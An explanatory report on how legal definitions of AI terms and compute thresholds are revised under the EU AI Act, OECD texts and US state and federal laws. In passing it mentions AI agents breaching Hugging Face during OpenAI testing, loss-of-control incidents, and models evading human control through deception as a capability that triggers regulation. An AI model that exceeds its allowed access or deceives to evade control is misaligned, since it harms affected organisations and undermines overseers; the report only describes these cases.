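| US National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | 2019, including "human-defined objectives" |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 2023, with small changes |
| Council of Europe's convention on AI (2024) | 2023, almost word for word |
| Colorado's AI Act (2024) | 2023, with the outputs in a different order |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 2023, without the list of outputs |

American federal law still uses the OECD's 2019 wording because later texts refer to the 2020 statute that copied it. President Trump's January 2025 executive order on AI defines the term by citing that statute, so it uses the older wording 14 months after the OECD replaced it.

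The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined an AI system partly by a list of techniques in an annex, which the Commission could have updated by delegated act. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, dropped the list and adopted a version of the OECD's definition. The adopted text, which appears in the Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, differs slightly from the OECD's 2023 version. It describes an AI system as "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", a phrase that the OECD used in 2019 and removed in 2023. The Act also provides that a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so a system that never changes after release can still qualify.

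Copying the definition has not settled every borderline case. The Act's recitals exclude software that only executes rules written entirely by people, which seems to exempt the tax calculator. But the European Commission counts systems that reason from knowledge encoded by experts, using operations such as sorting, searching and matching, which plenty of ordinary software also performs.

The Commission can't amend the AI Act's definition of an AI system on its own, and neither can the OECD. If the OECD revised its wording again, EU duties would stay the same until Parliament and the Council amended the Act. Parliament and the Council adopted the current wording before the Act entered into force in August 2024, and the definition began to apply on 2 February 2025, so no duty under the Act ever depended on an earlier version.

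### The layers of "high-impact capabilities"

The EU's category of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk has the two-layer structure described earlier, with a lasting concept above a replaceable test. Article 3(64) defines the concept, "high-impact capabilities", as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Several other provisions determine how it applies to a particular model.

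| Provision | Effect | Who can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3(64) | Defines high-impact capabilities | Parliament and the Council, by amending the Act |
| Article 51(1)(a) | Covers a model that has those capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools and benchmarks | The Commission, by adding benchmarks and indicators |
| Article 51(1)(b) | Lets the Commission designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact | The Commission, one model at a time |
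| Article 51(2) | Presumes the capabilities in a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP | The Commission, by delegated act |
| Article 52(2) | Lets a provider argue that its model is an exception | The Commission, by accepting the argument |

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met or will meet the threshold. It can use the notification to rebut the presumption. According to the Commission, the provider may argue that the model's capabilities do not match those of the most advanced models, and that the model therefore lacks the systemic risks associated with such capabilities.

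The European Commission can also designate models that fall below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel of independent experts. According to the Commission's question-and-answer page, the criteria include test results, the number of users, how easily the model scales and what tools it can use. Because Article 51(1)(b) refers to "capabilities or an impact", a very widely used model could qualify without being among the most capable. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

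The top layer is relative, so its coverage changes whenever developers release better models. A model trained with 2×10^25 operations in early 2023 was among the most advanced in the world. By the end of 2026 it was far behind, so under the wording of Article 3(64) it no longer has high-impact capabilities. The presumption still applies to it because its training compute hasn't changed. If the number of models above 10^25 grows as forecasters expect, more providers will be able to argue against the presumption on this ground. The Act treats a successful rebuttal as exceptional, but it could become routine if the threshold stays the same while models improve.

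The Commission's account of Article 51 is more consistent with raising the threshold than with lowering it. On the same question-and-answer page, the Commission explained that it might update the threshold so that it "continues to single out the most advanced models", and mentioned adding further thresholds. A lower threshold might cover more of the dangerous models, but it would single out the most advanced ones less well. The Commission's stated aim resolves, at least for the EU, the ambiguity about purpose in other uses of "frontier model".

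### Where the threshold review stands

In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 10^25 threshold, and that it had not committed to doing so. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note, seen by the news service MLex, that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. The Commission gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, which suggests that it was more willing to revise the number than to develop the capability criteria.

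It also had expert advice available. The Commission's Joint Research Centre began bringing experts together in September 2024, and JRC (2025) announced six external reports by them on classifying general-purpose models, including one on training-compute thresholds.

None of this had changed the law by 23 November 2026. On that date the European Commission's *Article 51* page, based on the Act as amended in July, still gave the threshold as 10^25 floating-point operations. Parliament and the Council had rewritten many other provisions that summer but had not changed this one.

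A new threshold could not take effect as soon as the Commission adopted the delegated act setting it. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. If the Commission had adopted the act on 1 December 2026, it would have entered into force around the beginning of March 2027, or June with an extension, unless both institutions had said earlier that they would not object.

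The Commission's own publications do not support a claim, made by at least one unofficial website about the Act, that the Commission has designated a model because of its capabilities. Neither the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) nor its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, an article of 25 November 2026, mentions a designated model. The panel's members had been in post only since June and were still working out the scope of their first tasks. They had contributed questions to the Commission's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about loss-of-control incidents, but the November article does not mention a qualified alert.

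The two announcements don't mention a designation, but that doesn't completely rule one out. However, Article 52(6), which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. A designation should appear on that list, subject to the protection of trade secrets, so the website's claim needs better evidence.

The 10^25 threshold is the EU definition most likely to change while providers already have duties under it. Those duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, the provider of a model at 4×10^25 would normally no longer have to assess systemic risks, report serious incidents or meet the Act's cybersecurity requirements for that model. It would still have to keep technical documentation, maintain a copyright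 policy and publish a summary of its training data, because these duties apply to general-purpose models of any size. California's SB 53 has no similar set of duties for models below its threshold.

Article 51(3) sets out when the Commission must amend the threshold, but not what happens to an inquiry or an unpaid fine when a model drops below it. The Act does provide for continuity if Parliament or the Council withdraws the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts, since those already in force remain valid. A similar provision for breaches and pending proceedings would remove much of the doubt about the effect of raising the threshold.

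### The 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models

In July 2025, the Commission issued guidelines that changed how it identifies a general-purpose model without changing the definition in the AI Act. Under Article 3(63), a model must still display "significant generality" and be able to perform a wide range of tasks competently. The guidelines add an indicator of when a model is likely to meet this definition.

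The Commission never published a formal draft. It set out the figure of 10^22 FLOP when it opened its consultation, in what Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* calls a "Preliminary Approach". The final guidelines raised the figure to 10^23 and combined it with a requirement that the model be able to generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video.

To illustrate the figure, the Commission used eight reference models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters. Their training compute ranged from 7.5×10^22 to 6.5×10^23 FLOP, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. All eight exceed the consultation's figure, but the model with the least training compute falls below the final one. The Commission describes 10^23 FLOP as typical for a model with a billion parameters trained on a large dataset. Using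 the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, such a model would reach 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens, which is a large dataset for a model of that size.

The tenfold increase did not by itself determine any model's status, because the figure is only an indication and a model below it can still qualify. But it did change which providers could expect the Commission to treat them as covered.

The guidelines also had to settle when a modified model counts as a new one. If every company that fine-tuned a model became the provider of a new model, thousands of small firms would owe documentation for products they had only adapted. If no modification ever counted, a company could retrain a model extensively and leave the original provider answerable for the result. The Commission chose an indicative ratio:

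modification compute > ⅓ × original training compute

If the original model took 3×10^25 operations to train, a company that fine-tunes it with 9×10^24 (30 per cent) does not become a provider, but one that uses 1.1×10^25 (about 37 per cent) does. That company's duties for the modified model are limited mainly to documenting its changes and the new data it used. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission expected few existing modifications to meet the test.

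Many companies don't know how much compute the original model took. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the guidelines provide substitute figures for companies that cannot reasonably find out or estimate the amount. For an original model with systemic risk, the substitute is a third of 10^25 (about 3.3×10^24). The company that used 9×10^24 would exceed that figure and become a provider, although it would not have become one had it known the true total. The substitute also changes with the threshold in Article 51. If the Commission raised that threshold to 10^26, a company that didn't know the original compute could do ten times as much fine-tuning before becoming a provider.

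The Commission published the guidelines on 18 July 2025, 15 days before the duties for general-purpose models began. A provider that had prepared for the 10^22 threshold had little time to adjust, but the Act's rules for these models did not yet apply. Mayer Brown (2026) gives the date as 18 July 2026, almost a year after the duties began, but this is probably an error for 2025. The Commission's announcement about enforcement in August 2026 lists the guidelines without describing them as new.

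### The new "safety component"

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legal text of the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, made the clearest revision of a statutory AI term so far when it amended the definition of "safety component" in Article 3(14) of the AI Act. The term matters because an AI system counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, and the product requires an independent conformity assessment. The provider of a high-risk system must, among other things, manage its risks, check its training data, keep logs and arrange for human oversight.

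The old definition covered a component that fulfils "a safety function" for a product or AI system, or one whose failure or malfunctioning "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". The new definition keeps all of that wording but adds that, for the first kind, the component's intended purpose must be "to prevent or mitigate risks" to people's health and safety or to property.

According to recital 7, the old definition was too unclear for providers to tell whether they were covered, and it risked classifying more systems as high-risk than the Act's approach justified. The provider determines the intended purpose. A system intended only to assist users, improve performance or efficiency, automate a task, add convenience or check quality for reasons other than safety does not fulfil a safety function. A system also does not fulfil a safety function merely because a manufacturer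 has built it into a regulated product.

The legislators also added three paragraphs to Article 6, which classifies high-risk systems. Paragraph 1a puts the exclusions from the recital into binding text. Paragraph 1b overrides them for any system whose failure "would endanger health and safety". Under paragraph 1c, a product does not meet the condition about independent assessment if it needs that assessment solely because of risks other than those to health and safety, such as radio interference.

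Four imaginary AI components in a lift show how the new rules work:

| Component | Is its purpose safety? | Could its failure endanger people? | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the doors closing on passengers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adjusts the speed for a smoother ride, but could brake too hard | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sends empty lifts to busy floors | No | No | No |
| Flags worn parts to save on maintenance, while inspectors still check the lift | No | No | No |

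The first three components probably had the same status under the old wording. The fourth arguably qualified then, because finding worn parts could be considered a safety function whatever the provider's reason for doing it. It no longer qualifies, because saving money on maintenance is not a safety purpose and the inspectors would catch a dangerous part anyway. The amendment excludes components that had only a loose connection with safety and whose failure would harm nobody. If the inspectors started relying on the system instead of checking for themselves, its failure could endanger people and it would qualify again.

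Because the provider determines the purpose, a company might be tempted to describe a system that detects fraying lift cables as a way to reduce downtime. But intended purpose under the Act depends partly on the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents, so a brochure advertising safer lifts would count against the company. Paragraph 1b also applies regardless of purpose.

The wording is less clear where only property is at risk. Article 3(14) still mentions "persons or property", but paragraph 1b mentions only health and safety. A comfort feature whose failure could flood an empty basement seems to meet Article 3(14), because the failure endangers property. But paragraph 1a appears to exclude the feature as a convenience, and paragraph 1b may not reverse that exclusion. A court would have to decide which provision prevails. The recital refers to systems "intended" solely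 for convenience, while paragraph 1a refers to systems "solely used" for it. This difference could also matter if a customer uses a product in a way its provider did not intend.

By the standards suggested earlier, this is a revision rather than a replacement. The law already addressed danger to people and property, and the new wording does so more narrowly. The change is also more than a clarification, because one of the legislators' stated reasons for it was that the old wording covered too much.

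The same regulation gave machinery makers a bigger exemption that does not depend on the definition. It moved machinery to a different list of product laws, so most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to AI in industrial machines. The Commission must write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. An AI system that stops a robot arm when a worker comes too close can still be a safety component, but most of the maker's duties will come from another law.

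### Grandfathering under Article 111

Grandfathering leaves existing products under the old rules when new rules begin to apply. Article 111 of the AI Act does this in several ways, and the 2026 regulation changed the dates.

| Product | On the market before | What its provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk system for a listed use, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 | Comply only if the design changes significantly |
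| High-risk system in a regulated product, such as a lift | 2 August 2028 | Comply only if the design changes significantly |
| High-risk system intended for public authorities | The date for its category | Comply by 2 August 2030 in any case |
| General-purpose AI model | 2 August 2025 | Comply by 2 August 2027 |
| System that generates synthetic text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Mark its output as artificial by 2 December 2026 |

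The old version of Article 111(2) protected high-risk systems placed on the market before 2 August 2026, although the duties for regulated products were not due to begin until a year later. The new version replaces the fixed date with a reference to the dates when the relevant duties begin, so the protection will extend automatically if legislators postpone the duties again. In August 2026, after the amendment had entered into force, the European Commission was still giving the old cut-off in its FAQ.

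The legislators also explained in recital 39 that the protection covers a type and model of system, not just individual units. If a manufacturer sells one lift with an AI door sensor in July 2028, it can still sell identical lifts in 2035 without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements. A competitor that sells its first lift in September 2028 must comply from the start. The rule spares manufacturers from recertifying products halfway through a production run, but it also gives them a reason to release products just before the deadline and then leave the design unchanged, even if a redesign would make the product safer.

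The protection ends with a "significant change" in design. The original recitals equate this with "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change made after release that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose. The maker of the door sensor could change the colour of its casing without losing the protection, but would lose it by starting to use the sensor to identify passengers by their faces, because that would alter its intended purpose.

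Software updates are harder to judge. If a system that learns after release stays within the limits its provider assessed in advance, the changes are not a substantial modification. But a grandfathered system may never have been assessed under the Act, so there may be no record of which changes its provider had planned. The provider and the regulator would have to compare the updated system with the version on sale before the deadline, so a careful provider would keep a detailed description of that version.

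Article 111 covers products that already exist when new duties take effect, but it does not address what happens to existing duties when a definition is narrowed. If the Commission raised the 10^25 threshold, a provider's continuing liability for failing to report a serious incident the month before would have to rest on the general principles of EU law.

### Were any duties already in force?

The regulation that redefined "safety component" entered into force on 27 July 2026, shortly before high-risk duties for listed uses were due to begin on 2 August. It postponed those duties to December 2027 and the duties for regulated products to August 2028. The listed uses include critical infrastructure, where the Act covers AI systems intended as safety components in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The original definition had formally applied since February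 2025, but no high-risk duty had yet depended on it.

| Term | When the wording or test changed | When duties under it began |
|---|---|---|
| "AI system" (OECD) | November 2023 | Never; the recommendation isn't binding |
| "General-purpose AI model" (Commission guidelines) | 18 July 2025 | 2 August 2025 |
| "Safety component" (AI Act) | 27 July 2026 | Due in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| "General-purpose AI model with systemic risk" (10^25 threshold) | No change by 23 November 2026 | 2 August 2025 |

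The 2026 regulation changed some rules already in force. Since February 2025, Article 4 had required companies that provide or use AI systems to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Companies now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy among their staff, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level. The change weakened the duty but left the Act's definition of "AI literacy" as it was.

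The legislators also defined "SME" (small or medium-sized enterprise), a term the Act had used without defining it in Article 3. Smaller companies had been entitled to lower maximum fines since August 2025, so the definition came after a rule that used the term. But it refers to the EU's standard definition from 2003, which most readers would have assumed anyway, and it classifies companies by size, not AI systems by what they do. EU drafters normally treat such references as including later amendments, so a future change to the standard definition could alter who benefits from the lower fines.

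The closest case to a redefinition after duties had begun is the extension of Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which lists prohibited AI practices and had applied since February 2025. Legislators added systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the new rules if it intends its system to generate such material, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it.

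The regulation added prohibited practices without removing any, so no existing duty lost its basis. The additions did not apply until 2 December 2026, which gave providers more than four months' notice after the regulation entered into force. Existing products were not exempt, so an image generator released in 2025 without adequate safeguards had to have them by that date or leave the EU market.

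## Revisions made in the United States

American lawmakers have rewritten the definition of the most advanced AI models many times since 2023, almost always in texts that had not yet taken effect. The threshold of 10^26 operations has hardly changed, and it appears in a presidential order, a vetoed California bill, three state laws and the leading federal proposals. The revisions have mostly concerned which other criteria to combine with it and who may change it.

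### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 defined "dual-use foundation model" in two ways, both of which *Legal Considerations* reproduces. Under the broad definition, a model needed at least tens of billions of parameters, had to work across a wide range of contexts, and had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples included helping non-experts make biological weapons, finding software flaws automatically for cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model also qualified if someone could easily modify it to perform such tasks, even if its developer had added safeguards.

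Deciding whether a model fits that description takes judgement, so Biden directed the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting and to update them "as needed on a regular basis". Until the department set them, developers had to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the models learned mainly from biological sequence data such as DNA. This interim rule covered a harmless model trained with 2×10^26 operations but not a general-purpose model trained with 5×10^25 that met the broad definition because it could help design a nerve agent.

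These duties had begun by January 2024, when the White House announced that it was using the Defense Production Act to make developers report. The Commerce Department proposed permanent conditions that September but had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, ending both the duties and the definition. The proposal is the closest federal officials have come to redefining an AI term while duties depended on it.

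The 10^26 figure may have had little practical effect in those 15 months. No model on the market exceeded it when Biden signed the order. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the first to do so was Grok 3, released a month after the revocation. But companies also had to report on models they were developing or planned to develop, so the figure could have mattered before then.

### Two ways to keep SB 1047 current

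The definition in California's SB 1047 changed more in the legislature than any other American definition. The senate's May 2024 version also covered models trained with less compute if they were likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of three each year, a model trained with about 1.1×10^25 operations in 2026 would have been covered.

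The comparison was difficult because it relied on a hypothetical 2024 model with more than 10^26 operations. The most capable models of the time had used 5×10^25 operations or fewer, according to *Legal Considerations*. A developer would have had to estimate how well the hypothetical model would have performed, and then predict before training whether its own model would match it.

The assembly replaced this clause with a requirement that training also cost more than $100 million. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million and prices halve every two years, the same money will buy 4×10^26 operations four years later, so the cost floor will in effect have raised the compute threshold fourfold without a vote.

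The assembly's version calculated training costs using the average price of cloud computing when training began. A model that cost $110 million to train in 2025 would therefore have remained covered in 2029, even if an identical run then cost less than $30 million. Falling prices would have exempted new models without changing the duties for existing ones.

Under California's SB 1047, the state's Government Operations Agency would have set the compute thresholds from January 2027, including a separate one for fine-tuned versions of covered models. It could not have changed the $100 million floor or replaced compute with another measure. If the agency had missed the deadline, the original definition would have applied until it adopted a regulation. Without that fallback, the law would have referred from 1 January to a number that did not exist, and developers could have argued that their duties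 had lapsed. But the fallback would also have let the agency leave the threshold at 10^26 operations indefinitely by doing nothing. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, so the arrangement was never tested.

### California's annual review

SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped both the cost floor and the agency's power to set a new number. Its duties took effect on 1 January 2026 (Inside Global Tech, *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation*, 2025), a year before the first official review of its definitions is due. Section 22757.14 limits that review to three terms and gives an aim for each. The California Department of Technology reproduces these aims alongside the current definitions.

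| Term | Current definition | What the term should apply to |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | A foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Foundation models at the frontier of AI development |
| Frontier developer | A person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model | Developers who are themselves at the frontier |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Well-resourced frontier developers |

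The last column gives the aim behind the term "frontier model", which is missing from the definition itself and which a new threshold could serve. This aim guides only the department's advice, so a developer above 10^26 can't use it to argue that its model is no longer at the frontier. But because legislators wrote the aim into the original law, it would help them show that an amended threshold was a revision of the old term.

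The phrase "at the frontier" suggests raising the threshold as the largest training runs grow. But the department must also assess developments relevant to the purposes of the chapter, which is about catastrophic risk, and efficient models below 10^26 may be a reason to lower the threshold. The department will probably have to say in its first report which consideration matters more.

The review does not cover "foundation model", "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident". A dangerous model trained only on protein sequences may not count as a foundation model, because SB 53 requires a broad data set and general outputs. If it doesn't, no new compute threshold would bring it under the law. Biden's placeholder had a separate compute threshold for such models.

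The department must also consider input from academics, industry, government and the open-source community, as well as thresholds used in international standards and federal rules. If a federal law or regulation adopts a definition, the department "shall align" its recommendation with that definition as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow. California's text stays the same until the legislature amends it, so it does not automatically follow changes in federal law.

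The department collected comments through an online form with a field for each of the three terms, and told contributors it might publish their responses under their names. It does not appear to have published any responses or a draft of its report. In August 2026 the official register, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed annual due dates from 2027 to 2039 but no filed reports.

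When California's expert working group circulated its draft policy report in 2025, LawAI, the institute behind *Legal Considerations*, agreed that thresholds would need updating in comments published as *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025). The working group's draft called for thresholds that officials could "readily" update "to avoid ossification". The law firm BCLP's *From Veto to Victory* quotes these words just after stating that the yearly review keeps the law current, but a yearly recommendation can't keep it current by itself.

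If the department recommends a change in January 2027 and the legislature passes an ordinary bill that year, the new definition would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. By then developers would have had duties under the old definition for two years. Of all the American definitions, this one is the most likely to be the first that legislators change while duties depend on it.

### New York's amendment and the Illinois copy

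New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating changes. Legislators made those changes in a separate bill, which she signed on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no one ever had a duty under the original definition.

The original text used a compute threshold similar to California's, with a $100 million minimum computing cost, and also covered models distilled from larger ones. The amendment removed the minimum and the distillation clause and adopted California's wording. The $500 million revenue test for large developers was new. The compute threshold was not, although an article on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' analyses, lists it among the amendment's additions.

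The amendment removed the minimum training cost from the definition, so it now covers a model trained with 3×10^26 operations for $80 million, which the original definition excluded. It also removed the clause on distillation. A model that took 2×10^25 operations to distill from a frontier model could have qualified before, but is now far below the compute threshold. Distillation may cut the compute needed by up to a factor of ten, so removing that clause could matter more for safety than removing the cost minimum.

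The RAISE Act's duties also changed. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), which compared the original bill with SB 53, New York would have prohibited deploying a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The final law relies instead on California-style frameworks and reports. A definition that seems too blunt for a ban may be acceptable for a duty to publish, so it made some sense to drop the cost floor and the ban together.

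A new office in New York's financial regulator can write rules to implement the law, including extra reporting requirements. From January 2028 it will also report to the governor and legislature on safety incidents and may recommend updates to the law. This links its recommendations to safety incidents, which California's review doesn't do. But the legislature did not clearly give the office power to change the 10^26 figure.

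Illinois adopted the same compute and revenue thresholds in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law's main addition is a yearly independent audit of large developers from January 2028, according to Mondaq's article. In Utah, a Republican bill with the same two thresholds died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

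Each state wrote the threshold into its own law, so amending one law doesn't change the others. If California raised its threshold to 10^27, a developer with a model at 3×10^26 would still owe safety reports in New York and Illinois. The developer would gain little until all three states had acted, and a careful company would keep following the strictest version everywhere. Industry groups dislike such differences between state laws. At a debate in December 2026, Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association warned that states could adopt different definitions of AI products, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

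### Federal proposals

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would have displaced certain state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. The categories of developer changed in the seven weeks between the two texts (U.S. House of Representatives, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026; U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

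| Term | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Frontier developer | Has trained or begun such a model, and had revenue above $50 million last year | Has trained or begun such a model |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million last year | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development, over 36 months |
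| Very large frontier developer | No such category | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development, over 36 months |

A start-up that earned $60 million last year and spent $1.5 billion on AI would have been an ordinary frontier developer under the June test and a large one under the July test. The July test covers companies that have raised large sums but sell little. It also differs from California's test. A company with $600 million in yearly revenue that had spent only $700 million on AI over three years would be large in California but not under the federal bill. If Congress passed the bill, California's technology department would have to decide whether copying the federal category would serve SB 53's purposes.

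The FRONTIER Act also takes its definition of artificial intelligence from the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, so it would carry the OECD's 2019 phrase "human-defined objectives" into a new law nearly three years after the OECD dropped it.

Its most original provision, section 3(f), would let a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, *increase* the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. The official would review them at least every two years and publish the result with reasons. Each threshold is supposed to be at the level that best identifies the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking account of algorithmic progress, hardware, training costs and inflation.

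Better algorithms are mainly a reason to lower a compute threshold, which the Under Secretary could not do. If a model trained with 5×10^25 operations turned out to be capable of helping someone make a weapon, only Congress could extend the bill to cover it. The bill's wording makes this gap harder to notice because it defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a *frontier model*, so on a literal reading a model below the threshold can't present catastrophic risk, however dangerous it is.

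Raising a threshold would reduce the government's powers as well as developers' obligations. Under section 8, the Commerce Secretary could suspend work on a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and no other federal official could restrict a model on that ground. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10^27, that emergency power would no longer apply to a model at 3×10^26.

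Under section 3(f), an increase could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication and would apply only to obligations "arising on or after its effective date", so earlier obligations would remain. Suppose the Under Secretary published an increase on 1 March 2028, effective 28 August. A developer that failed to report an incident in May would still owe the penalty in September, even though its model no longer met the definition. Fines of up to $1 million a day could arguably keep accumulating, since the duty arose in May and the developer still had not performed it. It is less clear whether the developer could abandon a safety framework it had published in 2027. A lawyer might argue that the duty to follow the framework arose on publication, or that it arises anew each day.

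As introduced, the bill would forbid states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause is meant to cover. But California's duties have been in effect since January 2026, and the state could reasonably claim they are not new.

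Trahan has since moved away from that approach. On 19 November she released a summary of a revised bill under which more protective state laws would survive, but ten days later she had not released the full text (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by 1 December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January will lapse, and Democrats will then control both chambers.

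Under the revised approach, definitions would help determine which state laws survive. A state that set its threshold at 10^25 operations would cover more models than the federal law and could claim that its law was more protective. If California raised its threshold to 10^27 while the federal threshold remained 10^26, the federal duties would still apply to the models that California's law no longer covered.

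Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, uses training cost and revenue instead of a count of operations to define the systems it covers. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in July. It covers a system that cost more than $100 million to train and earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). An older system could therefore fall outside the definition because customers moved to a newer one, even if its capabilities had not changed. The bill followed the breach at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents but might not have applied to it, because the breach began during testing with a model that OpenAI had not released.

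The current federal arrangement has no public threshold. Shortly before the June draft, Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary reviews of frontier models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, according to Mondaq, and can presumably change that decision much faster than an agency can finish a rule. Because the reviews are voluntary, a developer's legal duties don't change when its model enters or leaves the category. The director's discretion would be much harder to accept if fines depended on it.

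### Who should update the definition

*Legal Considerations* gives the main arguments for letting an agency redefine technical terms. Agencies can develop expertise in a narrow subject, write more detailed rules than a legislature has time for, and revise them more often. Congress can still put a general definition in the statute and leave the technical detail to the agency.

An agency needs staff and a deadline, as well as authority, to update technical terms. Biden's order gave the Commerce Department about as broad a power to do this as a drafter could write, but the department did not complete a single update in 15 months. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on LessWrong, objects that the July bill creates the position of Under Secretary in a definition and does little else to establish it. The June draft had authorised $100 million a year for the Center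 for AI Standards and Innovation, along with special powers to pay technical experts more. An underfunded office would have trouble judging algorithmic progress for itself and might have to rely on figures from the companies whose status it was deciding.

Supporters of legislative control point out that a definition determines who is regulated, and that elected representatives should answer for that choice. A statute is also harder to challenge in court than a regulation, which a company can attack by arguing that the agency exceeded its powers. This advantage matters more now that judges no longer defer to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws.

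Some bills let officials propose changes to a definition but not make them. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have required the Commerce Secretary to recommend changes at least every two years, based on what models could do. Under another proposal, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Energy Secretary could write a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. A joint resolution normally needs a vote in each chamber and the president's signature, just like a bill, so this process would save Congress the work of drafting but probably not much time.

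| Text | Who could change the definition | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Commerce Department | Any of the technical conditions for reporting |
| SB 1047, final version | State agency | The compute thresholds |
| SB 53 | Legislature, after a yearly recommendation | Anything |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Under Secretary of Commerce | The numbers, upwards only |
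| Energy Department bill | Energy Secretary with Congress | The whole definition |

Legislators seem to have become more cautious about delegation since 2023. The order let officials change any technical condition, while the later texts let them only change numbers, only raise them, or only give advice. These limits protect companies from sudden new duties but make it harder to respond if compute stops being a useful measure.

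*Legal Considerations* raises another possibility, in which an agency would update a list instead of a definition. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a chemical is "new" if it is not on an inventory that the Environmental Protection Agency maintains. A law could similarly define frontier models as those whose capabilities and risks regulators do not yet understand, and a model would leave the category once they did. "Frontier" would then keep the same meaning for decades. But a well-understood model can still be dangerous, so the law would need another category for known risks. Otherwise, the safety duties for a model would end just when officials had learned what those duties should be.

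### Regulating companies instead of models

If legal definitions of AI models keep going out of date, legislators could attach duties to developers instead. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest basing those duties on a trigger such as a company's total yearly spending on AI research or computing. American law already regulates banks and insurers, whose risky products change quickly, at the company level.

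They accept proxies in general but argue that training compute has become a poor one. In September 2024, about two weeks before the veto of SB 1047, OpenAI released an early version of o1, which reasons at length before it answers, and a much smaller version called o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. They think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. Even if a competent agency regularly updated the threshold, training compute would still not measure abilities that come from other sources.

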